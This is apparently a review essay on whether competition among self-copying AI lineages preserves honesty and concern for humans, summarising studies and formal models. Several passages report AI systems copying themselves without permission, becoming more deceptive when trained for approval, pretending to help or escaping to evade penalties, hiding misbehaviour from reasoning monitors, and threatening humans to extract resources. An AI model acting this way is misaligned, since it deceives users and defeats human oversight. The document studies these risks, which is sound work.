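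Domestication would end if AIs began to copy themselves without permission. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but say that the behaviour makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also argue that breeders can judge a complicated AI only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

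Boudry agrees that AIs reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and thinks this will probably happen at some point. Attempts to destroy them would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt down the others. Being useful to people would not protect a value among the escaped AIs. Their curiosity would last only if it helped them find new computers or avoid capture, and an interest in human welfare would probably hinder them.

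There is no agreed way to tell how close AI is to this point. Rana and Singh (2026) say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when a system can evolve enough to require controls.

### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how a model's honesty changes when the model learns from competing for human approval. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write ads for electronic products from Amazon descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be truthful.

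For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The simplest training method taught the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. The second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. For each task, El and Zou trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024.

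After training with text feedback, the models won more than half of their contests against their original versions. Llama won 55.9% in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%, respectively.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the share of messages in which it found each kind, before and after training with text feedback:

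| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

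Bad behaviour became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. In one advertisement, the trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular.

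El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute rates in the table. The largest is 188.6%, for disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but even after that increase GPT-4o found no disinformation in more than 95% of Qwen's posts. A small percentage can still matter when a model writes millions of posts. But the results do not show that dishonest models drive out honest ones, because El and Zou trained each model separately and did not let lineages grow or shrink.

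The experiment also doesn't show that dishonesty caused the success. Llama's win rate in sales was 5.9 percentage points above the 50% baseline, but only 2.6% of its pitches were misleading. Even if every misleading pitch won only because it was misleading, more than half of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales barely improved, which looks more like the accidental changes in traits that Soubki and colleagues studied than a trade of honesty for sales.

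The same figures give a rough upper limit of 2.6 points on how much honesty would lower Llama's win rate of 55.9%, a loss of about 5%. That limit is too high to be reassuring, because a lineage that lost 5% of its growth every generation would have less than 1% of the total after 100 generations. The true loss could be much lower. It could also be higher if GPT-4o missed many misleading claims, or if exaggerations too mild to count as misleading helped sell the products.

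El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The increase in bad behaviour was less consistent. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts rather than life stories, the models again became more successful. Misleading sales pitches and populist language rose by an average of 18% and 19% respectively, relative to their original levels, but disinformation in campaigns did not increase on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The effect of competition on a model's values therefore depends on what the audience rewards.

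One incident during the study supports the domestication view. El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's service, but its safety system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media. OpenAI controlled selection in the election market, as a careful breeder would, but left it to customers in the other two.

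### When AIs choose other AIs

Human buyers may not always do the selecting. El and Zou point out that if people send AI agents to shop for them, sellers will train their models to persuade those agents. A simulated audience would then realistically represent the market. If the buying agents compared only price and performance, an interest in humans would not help the selling agents make sales.

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that honesty does poorly in such markets unless something makes it profitable. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language models bargain when each side knew things the other didn't. Training them with RL to get better deals made them deceptive under several training set-ups. Unlike El and Zou's sales task, bargaining gives a model an obvious reason to lie, because the other side's mistakes can increase its own profit.

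In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI customers could hire AI experts that knew more about the customers' needs than the customers did. The experts, which ran on GPT-5.1, behaved dishonestly by default. When the agents met only once, customers often stayed away because they did not trust the experts, even when the prices gave the experts no reason to cheat. Over repeated rounds, the experts quickly lowered their prices and the customers returned, with most going to a single expert.

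That concentration could make selection much harsher than in the growth arithmetic, where a lineage with a 1% disadvantage loses 1% of its growth. If nearly every buyer chose the best offer, a seller whose values made its offer slightly worse could lose almost all its business at once. A human customer might not notice such a small difference, or might stay loyal anyway, but an AI could compare every seller each time it bought something.

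The rules of a market can also change how much an AI system loses by keeping a value. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that most research on dishonest agents measures the problem or tries to change the model, although the owner of a marketplace controls the incentives. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested warranties as an incentive in a simulated online shop, where AI sellers faced rising fees, heavy debts or a price war. It compared markets where sellers had only their reputations to lose with markets where they also offered warranties. Warranties reduced deception almost to zero when sellers faced rising fees or heavy debts, but made little difference in a price war.

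## Check whether humans would repay the value

Warranties reduced deception in the simulated shop because they made cheating expensive for the seller who did it. People could instead reward AI systems that care about them with extra business, computing power or repairs. An interest in humans would then slow a lineage's growth less, or even speed it up. But this works only if lineages with that interest get more of these benefits than their rivals do.

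### Why benefits to everyone do not help

Suppose one lineage gives up 1% of its growth in every generation to improve public health. Healthier people build more data centres, and as a result every lineage multiplies by 1.2 times as much per generation as it otherwise would. The helpful lineage gains far more than it gave up. But its rival gains just as much and gave up nothing, so the ratio between them still changes by the same factor:

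(0.99 × 1.2) / 1.2 = 0.99

The helpful lineage therefore loses ground as quickly as if nobody had benefited.

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines' existence would depend on them. Lo and Zhao begin with this suggestion and explain why dependence alone is not enough to ensure kind treatment. Every AI lineage might need a thriving human population, but each would grow fastest by leaving the other lineages to support that population.

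### A model of repayment

Lo and Zhao use a model to show when repayment could sustain helpful behaviour. Its population consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. In each generation, or cycle of training and deployment, an instance either provides a service to humans (the "aligned action") or uses all its resources to make more instances (the "self-directed action"). Each lineage inherits a probability *f* of taking the aligned action, so *f* is also the share of its instances that help.

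Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the weights that all the copies share, hits every instance at once. The instances then need someone to restore them. The model uses these quantities:

- *c* is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping.
- *p* is the probability of a shock in each generation.
- *s* is how accurately humans aim their repayment. They repay a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
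- *H* is how many instances human restoration provides after a shock for each instance that humans repay, and *A* is how many the lineage can restore by itself for each instance it had.
- *m* is how many instances a self-directed instance produces in a normal generation without any reward.
- *B* is the reward that humans give in normal generations, as a fraction of *m*.

The average number of instances that each one leaves to the next generation is:

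| Action | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | sH + A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)H + A | m[1 + (1 − s)B] |

A lineage's growth in each generation is the average of the two rows, weighted by *f* and 1 − *f*. Because growth multiplies across generations, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, not the highest average growth. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses 99.9% of its instances ends up at about half its original size.

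Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the value of *f* that grows fastest in the long run. Let r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if humans repay at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Provided that humans can restore at least some instances:

- If r = 0, the best *f* is 0.
- If r is above 0 and rB ≥ c, the best *f* is 1.
- If r is above 0 and rB < c, the best *f* is:

f* = p[1 + (1 − s)B] / (c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(A/H)/r

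A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

The first term is the hedge, which works like insurance. A lineage that helps humans gives up some growth in normal times so that they will restore it after a shock. The second term is leakage, the protection that self-directed instances get when humans restore them by mistake. The third is substitution, the protection that a lineage can provide for itself. Leakage and substitution both reduce the value of the insurance.

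If humans give no rewards in normal generations, B is zero and the formula becomes:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(A/H)/r

Suppose that a shock happens once every 50 generations on average (p = 0.02) and helping takes a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.10). The results are:

| Accuracy, s | Self-recovery relative to human capacity, A/H | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share, f* |
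|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20% | 12.25% | 0 | 7.75% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 0 | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20% | 12.25% | 12.25% | 0 |

Humans who are right 90% of the time therefore get less than half of the help they could have had. Those who are right less than about 86% of the time get none, even from AIs that cannot recover without them. Once AIs can restore a fifth as much as humans can, even humans who are always right get no help.

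These figures also suggest that an AI that wants to help people all the time would be at a disadvantage. In the first row of the table, a lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock because nobody restores it. But a lineage that always helps loses about 5% per generation, on average, relative to one that helps 20% of the time. If the two started at the same size, the one that always helps would typically be less than 1% of its rival's size after 100 generations. An AI that cared about humans as an end could match its rival only by acting on that concern less often than it wanted to.

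### Why regular rewards do more than rescue

Rewards in normal generations make a large difference. With the same *p* and *c*, an accuracy of 0.9 and no self-recovery, the formula gives:

| Reward, B | Aligned share, f* |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 12.5% | 100% |

At 12.5% the expected reward covers the whole cost of helping, so a lineage does best by always helping, even if shocks never happen. Lo and Zhao compare the condition rB ≥ c with Hamilton's rule in biology, under which evolution favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Accuracy corresponds to relatedness because it determines how much of the benefit returns to those who help.

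This is the best case for expecting a value to last when it puts AIs at a competitive disadvantage. It holds even if AIs become able to recover by themselves, and ordinary customers could provide the reward by paying more for systems that treat people well. However, B is a fraction of what an AI instance produces, so if AI systems came to produce a thousand times as much as humans, humans could not afford to add an eighth to the growth of most of them.

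Customers would also have to want the particular value, so they are more likely to repay an interest in human welfare than curiosity that goes beyond what is useful to them.

### How the repayment could stop

AIs could make themselves less dependent on human help. In one version of the model, a lineage can spend resources either on helping people or on its own means of recovery, such as backups. If H is 1, accuracy is 0.9 and *c* is 0.10, each unit spent on helping yields 8 units of restoration from humans. Once a unit spent on backups yields more than 8, selection favours dropping the help entirely rather than reducing it gradually.

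The same thing can happen without any new technology if humans have a fixed capacity for repairs. Suppose humans aim perfectly and A/H starts at 0.05, which gives an aligned share of about 15%. Each time the AI population doubles, humans can do half as much for each instance, so A/H doubles. After two doublings the aligned share is below 1%. Repairs such as software patches avoid this problem because they can serve any number of copies.

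Humans might also stop directing their repayment to the AIs that helped them. Someone has to find out which AIs really helped, and people who leave this work to others still enjoy the results. Lo and Zhao prove that if the benefits are shared equally, selection eliminates the people who check. Checking can last if the checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people check. More checking leads to more helpful AIs, which make checking more worthwhile.

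The model treats checking as an inherited human trait, which would take many generations to disappear. This is probably the least realistic part of the argument. Companies could stop paying for checks within a year, but governments could pay for them out of taxes, as they do for food inspections.

### Why some help may not be enough

Even if selection preserves some helpful behaviour, humans may need more. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects become stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If nothing limits this influence, the minimum aligned share for human survival is:

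harm per self-directed instance / (benefit per aligned instance + harm per self-directed instance)

If a self-directed instance does half as much harm as an aligned one does good, at least a third of instances must be aligned, so a share of 20% would be too low. (The minimum is lower if AI's influence has a limit, because ordinary population growth can offset some of the harm.)

Below the minimum, the outcome depends on whether AIs still need people. If AIs can outgrow humanity without human help, the human population falls towards zero. If they need people to recover from shocks, and their influence on humans is limited, the population declines but does not fall to zero, because a smaller population can restore fewer AIs, which then do less harm. Dependence can therefore give people some protection even when it does not make AIs helpful enough.

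Chance can matter too. Lo and Zhao simulated AIs that could recover by themselves, starting with an aligned share below the required 32%. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the AIs, giving the human population time to grow. This growth increased its capacity for repairs and raised the aligned share above the minimum. In another run that started the same way but had only one early shock, the AIs multiplied too quickly and humanity declined towards extinction. Humans reached the safe level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations.

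To see how demanding the requirement is, Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of the model's quantities, with no rewards and no self-recovery. The aligned share exceeded the required minimum in only 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% in normal generations raised this to 36.4%, and more favourable ranges for all the main quantities, without rewards, raised it to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival, but they show that the result depends heavily on assumptions nobody can yet check.

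### Penalties and what happens after they end

People could restrict harmful AIs instead of rewarding helpful ones. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes a fraction of the offspring of any instance that humans judge to be self-directed. An AI can avoid the penalty by helping, by pretending to help or by escaping to computers that humans do not control. Suppose these three responses reduce growth by 10%, 15% and 20% respectively, and humans misjudge 10% of the instances that neither pretend nor escape. Growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed AI is then:

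| Penalty | Self-directed | Really helps | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real help grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty does not offset the disadvantage of helping. A larger one punishes honest mistakes so heavily that pretending to help is safer than helping. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment with a similar result, in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

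Helpfulness produced by restrictions can also disappear when the restrictions end. If humans then repay AIs at random and helping reduces growth by 5%, a lineage that always helps falls to about 8% of its previous size relative to a self-directed rival after 50 generations, provided shocks are rare. Lo and Zhao assume that one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

The decline can also be slow enough to mislead people. In simulations where humans kept aiming their restoration fairly well, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after restrictions ended. But the long-run shares were only 48%, 20% and 38% in the three cases tested, and the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to them.

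### How far to trust the model

The model's results depend heavily on the probability of a shock, but nobody has a record of AI failures to estimate it from. Companies also decide which systems to build and repair, and their decisions could speed up selection or reverse it.

Another assumption is that instances of one lineage act independently, so that some help while others do not. But copies of the same model may behave alike. If every copy took the same action in each generation, a lineage would do best by either always helping or never helping. Under Lo and Zhao's formula for this case, with p = 0.02, c = 0.10, no rewards and perfect targeting, always helping does better only if self-recovery is below about 0.6% of human capacity. With a targeting accuracy of 0.9, it never does better.

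The model also describes AIs' behaviour without including their motives. An AI that helps in order to be restored counts as equally aligned with one that helps because it cares about people, if they help equally often. But the AI that wants to be restored would stop helping as soon as it could recover by itself, and people would most need an AI that cares about them at that point.

### Which motives survive when others can see them

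Economists have studied how motives themselves evolve, using a method that Güth and Yaari proposed in 1992. People usually have preferences that guide their actions, and those actions bring them material gains such as food or money. Preferences that lead to larger gains then become more common, even if the people who hold them want something other than material gain. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats:

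| Your choice | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | You gain 2 | You gain 0 |
| Cheat | You gain 4 | You gain 1 |

Selfish players cheat each other and gain 1 each. Now suppose a few newcomers prefer mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperator. If players can see one another's preferences, the newcomers can cooperate with one another and cheat selfish players. They gain 2 from one another and 1 from everyone else, so they do better on average and spread. If preferences are hidden and players meet at random, the newcomers can't tell whom to trust, so they lose this advantage.

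Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved a more general version for two-player games. If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this game means that both players cooperate. If preferences are hidden, neither player in a stable outcome could gain by acting differently, which here means that both cheat.

Most of this work matches members of a single population who are equally likely to play either role, but humans and AIs are separate populations with different abilities. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) finds that, for players from separate populations, efficiency matters whenever there is some chance of seeing the other side's preferences. But when the sides differ, an outcome can be efficient and still be terrible for one of them. An AI taking all the sunlight would be efficient in this sense if any change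 in humans' favour left the AI with less.

Visibility can also reward aggression. In another of Alger and Weibull's games, two players compete for a prize. A player who is known never to back down wins it from any sensible opponent, because fighting would hurt them both. With Alger and Weibull's numbers, selection leads to a population in which about 77% of players are always aggressive. If people can see an AI's values, they might obey a ruthless AI as well as trust one that cares about them.

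### When like meets like

Unselfish motives can also survive when others can't see them, if those who hold them tend to meet each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, let *k* be the probability that a rare type meets its own kind. A rare player who always cooperates gains 2*k* on average, while the cheats around it gain about 1. Cooperation therefore spreads if *k* is above 1/2.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that if preferences are hidden, evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and morality. People with these preferences choose the action that maximises:

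(1 − k) × (own gain, given what the other does) + k × (own gain if both did the same)

The first part is selfish. The second part depends on what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea from Kant. An earlier version of the paper, *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012), connects this result with Hamilton's work on relatives, who are more likely than strangers to share inherited tendencies.

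AI systems could interact with copies of themselves very often, since one company may run thousands of copies of the same model. This would favour cooperation between the copies, but it gives them no reason to cooperate with people.

AIs and people may also choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes always win in this case. Attracting partners can therefore help a value survive, but only if those partners have something to offer.

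### Whether anyone can see an AI's values

People cannot yet reliably identify an AI's values, and its behaviour is poor evidence of them when a grader may be watching. The tests on o3 showed how much a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader wants.

Hidden values are a particular problem for an AI that cares about humans for their own sake. Such an AI would still care about people when it no longer needed their help, so people would have good reason to restore it first and give it more responsibility if they could see that it cared. When they can't see this, an AI that only pretends to care gets the same treatment and can stop helping whenever that is useful to it.

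Selection would affect both the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models these abilities evolving together with preferences, and finds that in nearly all games only efficient outcomes can be stable. That is encouraging, but it only describes where evolution can settle. It doesn't guarantee that human inspectors will keep up with AIs that change much faster than people do.

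AIs may be able to read one another much better than people can read them. Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, points out that they could inspect each other's code and internal activity or share their thoughts directly. Seeing each other's values would then make it easier for AIs to cooperate with each other, but not with humans.

### Millidge's case that competition creates values

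Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that competition among many AIs might produce values that people would recognise, because human values also came from competition. Groups that cooperate defeat individuals who do not, so people evolved affection and friendship, as well as anger, which leads them to punish cheats. He describes curiosity and play as drives to explore, which many animals share because they have to learn. Societies later turned these tendencies into ideas such as justice and duty, which help larger groups cooperate.

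He also doubts that competition makes all the competitors alike. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, but the ocean contains many kinds of plankton. When one kind becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. This is a good reply to the claim that only one design can survive, but it gives less reason to expect human values to survive, because thousands of species can coexist without any of them having those values.

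Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, and ways to communicate and remember who cheated. They must also sometimes be unable to work out the best action. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot calculate when stealing would benefit them. AIs that could do this calculation might cooperate without anything like moral values, just as a planner can investigate without being curious.

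Commenters on the LessWrong version of the talk, *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, think this last condition fails sooner than Millidge suggests. One points out that even ordinary people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful, so an AI that cooperates only because it benefits would betray its partners when it stopped benefiting, whereas a real friend values the friendship itself. Another accepts that AIs might develop trust and reputations, but sees no reason to expect their alliances to include humans. Corporations also have reputations and make agreements, but a world of only corporations would be dead.

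### Cooperation between unequal parties

The most serious objection in the thread is that human cooperation evolved among people of similar power. A commenter suggests looking instead at how humans have treated other animals, which is much less encouraging.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why power matters. Suppose the gains are the same as before, that there is a probability *d* of another round after each one, and that a player who is cheated never cooperates again. An AI that always cooperates gains 2 per round. If it cheats, it gains 4 once and then *v* in every later round. Cooperation pays if:

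d ≥ 2 / (4 − v)

Between equals, *v* is 1, so cooperation is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. If the AI is strong enough to gain 1.9 without human cooperation, the chance has to be at least 95%. If it can gain more than 2, no chance is high enough, because it does better without human cooperation than with it. Reputation and a long memory cannot solve this problem if humans have no way to penalise cheating.

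Weaker parties can sometimes protect themselves by joining forces. Millidge notes that an AI could be more powerful than any other single agent without being more powerful than all of them together. Humans might therefore survive as members of an alliance, especially if many of the AIs in it already cared about people. He recommends making as many AIs as possible care about humans, so that those AIs would unite against the ones that did not. This could work even if humans were less powerful than AIs, but only if the friendly AIs kept their values while competing.

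In reply to his critics, Millidge accepts that competition does not always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans. He also hopes that brain implants could make people more useful partners by letting them communicate with AIs as fast as AIs do with each other. One commenter expects this to come too late, arguing that before any stable alliance formed, selfish AIs that copy themselves quickly could exploit people's willingness to cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them.

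## Check whether the cost can be postponed, and whether competition can be limited

The growth arithmetic was based on the assumption that a lineage acts on its value in every generation, so it falls a little further behind each time. But a patient AI could compete exactly as its rivals do until it was safe to stop, and only then act on its values. Holding those values would then put it at almost no competitive disadvantage.

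### Compete first and spend later

In 2019, Paul Christiano gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to the claim that agents with any values can gain power as effectively as their rivals by copying the rivals' strategies. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which the first player could use any winning strategy the second player had.

Suppose AIs with aims of their own hold 1% of the world's resources, and humans with obedient AIs hold the other 99%. If the independent AIs start companies and invest the profits, the obedient AIs can do the same on behalf of humans. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and each using the independent AIs' strategy. By symmetry, these groups and the independent AIs should all do equally well on average, so humans should keep about 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano, who credits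 this argument to Jessica Taylor, calls the influence "flexible" because its owners can decide later what to do with it.

Saving can be far better than spending a little each generation. Suppose a lineage spends 1% of its resources on its values each generation and the remainder doubles. After 100 generations it has 27% of the total, as in the earlier table, and a rival that started at the same size and spent nothing has the other 73%. The lineage's total spending is only about 1% of what it now owns. If it had saved instead, it would own 2.7 times as much and could spend all of it on its values.

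Copying a strategy doesn't always work, though. Christiano thinks the assumption is most likely to fail because people don't know how to make AIs share their goals. If every very capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Copying also depends on how many others have the same values, because a common strategy is to help them. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but a lone AI that cares about humans gains little from it if all the other AIs are indifferent to humans.

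One critic imagines a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's strategy, which turns out to be shooting first. A defender can fairly reply that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, and the gunfighter could have thought of shooting first himself. But this doesn't help people who don't know they are in a fight, so the assumption is more convincing for slow contests, such as building up wealth, than for surprise attacks.

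### Shulman's estimate

In 2012, Carl Shulman proposed the strategy of competing for resources now and using them for what one values later, according to Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to create happy lives, while the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land.

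The first civilisation's probes have to carry an extra instruction to create happy lives once the expansion is over. Shulman suggested that this might add a billionth to the information they carry. Since data storage would be a small part of a probe's mass, he guessed that the instruction might slow the probes by only a trillionth. By the time the faster probes had travelled 10 billion light years, the slower ones would be 0.01 light years behind, which is less than four light days. Collisions and differences in the spacing of stars would affect their progress much more.

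Nobody has built such a probe, so these figures are guesses. But even if Shulman underestimated the delay by a factor of a million, the slower probes would be only 10,000 light years behind after travelling 10 billion.

His argument also requires the race to end. It would, because space is expanding and carrying distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how much there is to compete for. In an endless universe, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. The instruction also has to survive until the race ends. Shulman expects this to be easy because computers can compare copies and correct errors. That is much safer than training a successor, as in the experiment with owl-loving models, but it works only while a lineage is copying a finished design.

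The economist Robin Hanson agreed that the plan could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

How patient an AI has to be depends on how it values resources. Suppose it values results in the next generation at a fraction γ of results now, and its resources multiply by *g* per generation. If value grows in proportion to resources, it should save everything as long as:

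γ × g > 1

If its resources double each time, it should save even if it cares only 51% as much about the next generation's results. But if each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, the best plan over an unlimited future is to spend this fraction in every generation, however fast its resources grow:

1 − γ

With γ at 0.99, the AI spends 1% per generation, the rate that reduced the lineage's share to 27%. In the earlier calculation of humans' share, an AI that valued resources this way always left humans something, but valuing resources this way also makes it worse at waiting.

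Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that altruists could gain a growing share of wealth, because people who want to benefit future generations may save more. However, other people might make the most important decisions before altruists have built up that wealth. A patient person can also be selfish or mistaken about what is good, so competition that rewards patience doesn't necessarily reward concern for humans.

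### Values that can wait and values that cannot

An AI that wants to understand the universe can usually postpone studying it, because most stars will still be there later and the AI will have better instruments. It has less reason to wait with things that might disappear in the meantime, such as human civilisation, although an AI that only wanted information might be satisfied with good records. A curiosity drive is harder to postpone than a wish for knowledge because it pushes the AI to investigate now, so an AI that waited would have to suppress or delete the drive.

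Keeping present humans alive and free cannot wait, because an AI that lets them die can't use its later wealth to bring them back. The resources they need are tiny compared with what space contains. Rivals that can threaten those humans put the AI at a larger disadvantage. Christiano's example is an AI that cares only about paperclips and threatens to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people rely on. The paperclip AI has no similarly vulnerable population to protect, although he notes that machines also rely on complicated infrastructure that an enemy could attack.

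Suppose a friendly AI would give up 30% of its resources rather than lose humanity. A rival that credibly threatened to kill everyone could demand almost that much, even if keeping people alive took only a billionth of those resources. The friendly AI could adopt a policy of never giving in, which would discourage threats if rivals believed it. If they didn't, people might die before its refusals convinced them.

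Christiano considers putting people into storage and reviving them when the danger has passed. He thinks this could work, but that most people would be very unhappy, and they certainly wouldn't be free in the meantime. People are also vulnerable to persuasion. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. Preventing this might require cutting people off from most contact with one another.

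An AI can postpone acting on an interest in humans if it doesn't matter to the AI which humans exist. For example, an AI that wanted humanity to flourish eventually could let everyone die, win the competition, and then create new people from stored DNA. It would compete almost as well as an AI with no interest in humans, but its interest would not protect people alive today.

An AI also cannot postpone following a rule against deceiving anyone, because the rule restricts how it gains power. Such a rule is a deontological constraint, meaning that it forbids an action even when the action would have better results. An AI that only wanted less deception in the world could lie until it won and then reward honesty, but an AI that refuses to deceive cannot use that strategy while the competition lasts.

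How much growth an honest lineage loses depends on how often lying would help it. If a lie would help in one generation out of 100, and would increase growth by 10% in that generation, honesty would reduce its growth by about 0.1% per generation on average. In the earlier table, a lineage with that disadvantage still had a 38% share after 500 generations. It could do better if customers recognised its honesty and paid more for it.

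### Races that everyone would rather avoid

In a July 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked which of these problems would remain even if people could make AIs want exactly what they intended. He expects machines to do almost every job better than humans, but doesn't think this alone would make human values lose. Parents don't need to be good at fighting to protect the children they love, because they can hire a security guard and decide what the guard protects.

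Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is a race that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race in which both sides would rather have spent the money on something else. The other is a failure of strategy-stealing, in which one side has an advantage because of what it values.

For example, suppose two civilisations are dividing up a region of space. Each can save its resources or burn a fifth of them to expand faster. If both do the same, they get half the region each, but if only one burns, it gets 80%. The table shows how much of the region's resources each has left to use, as a percentage of the total:

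| | Rival saves | Rival burns |
|---|---|---|
| You save | You have 50, rival has 50 | You have 20, rival has 64 |
| You burn | You have 64, rival has 20 | You have 40, rival has 40 |

Each side does better by burning, whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 50. An agreement that both could trust would solve the problem, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier.

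Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where such a race might lead if nobody stopped it. In his model, colonists settle at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumes that colonists have varied values, that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, and that the race has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is in front. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds, ignoring seeds that find their target already occupied, is:

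G = number of seeds launched ÷ number needed for one to survive the journey

Suppose a colony grows for a century and then launches 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives, founding ten new colonies. Colonists who left sooner with fewer seeds, or aimed further away, would found fewer colonies but get ahead. Others could overtake them by going even faster. This continues until each colony at the very front launches just enough seeds to replace itself (G = 1). Colonists who used resources for anything that didn't keep them at the front would fall behind.

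Hanson expects the colonists left behind to hurry after the others rather than build lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. This leaves more room for patient values than the paper's title suggests, because the leading colonists would ignore resources that took too long to exploit, perhaps including most starlight, and a slower lineage could follow and use them. Hanson says the model's most serious omission is perhaps that it leaves out these slower waves, which would have different preferences.

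The first colonists might all prefer to stop racing, but if they continue, selection will favour those who value being in front, and the race can end up led by colonists who want it. An agreement therefore has to come early, while most competitors still want one. Hanson (2008) makes the related point that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era".

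### Rivals that want power for its own sake

Carlsmith's main example of a real failure of strategy-stealing is a power-maximising rival that wants growth and resource use for their own sake. Such agents are sometimes called "locusts". A paperclip maker that reached a new galaxy would want to keep most of it to make paperclips, whereas a power maximiser might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

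The paperclip maker would gain from an agreement to save, but the power maximiser would not, because it doesn't want anything left over. A friendly civilisation could still copy the power maximiser, which in the table above would leave the civilisation with 40 rather than 20. But if keeping up meant burning 90% of everything, even a civilisation with half the region would have only 5 left, which the power maximiser would regard as a success.

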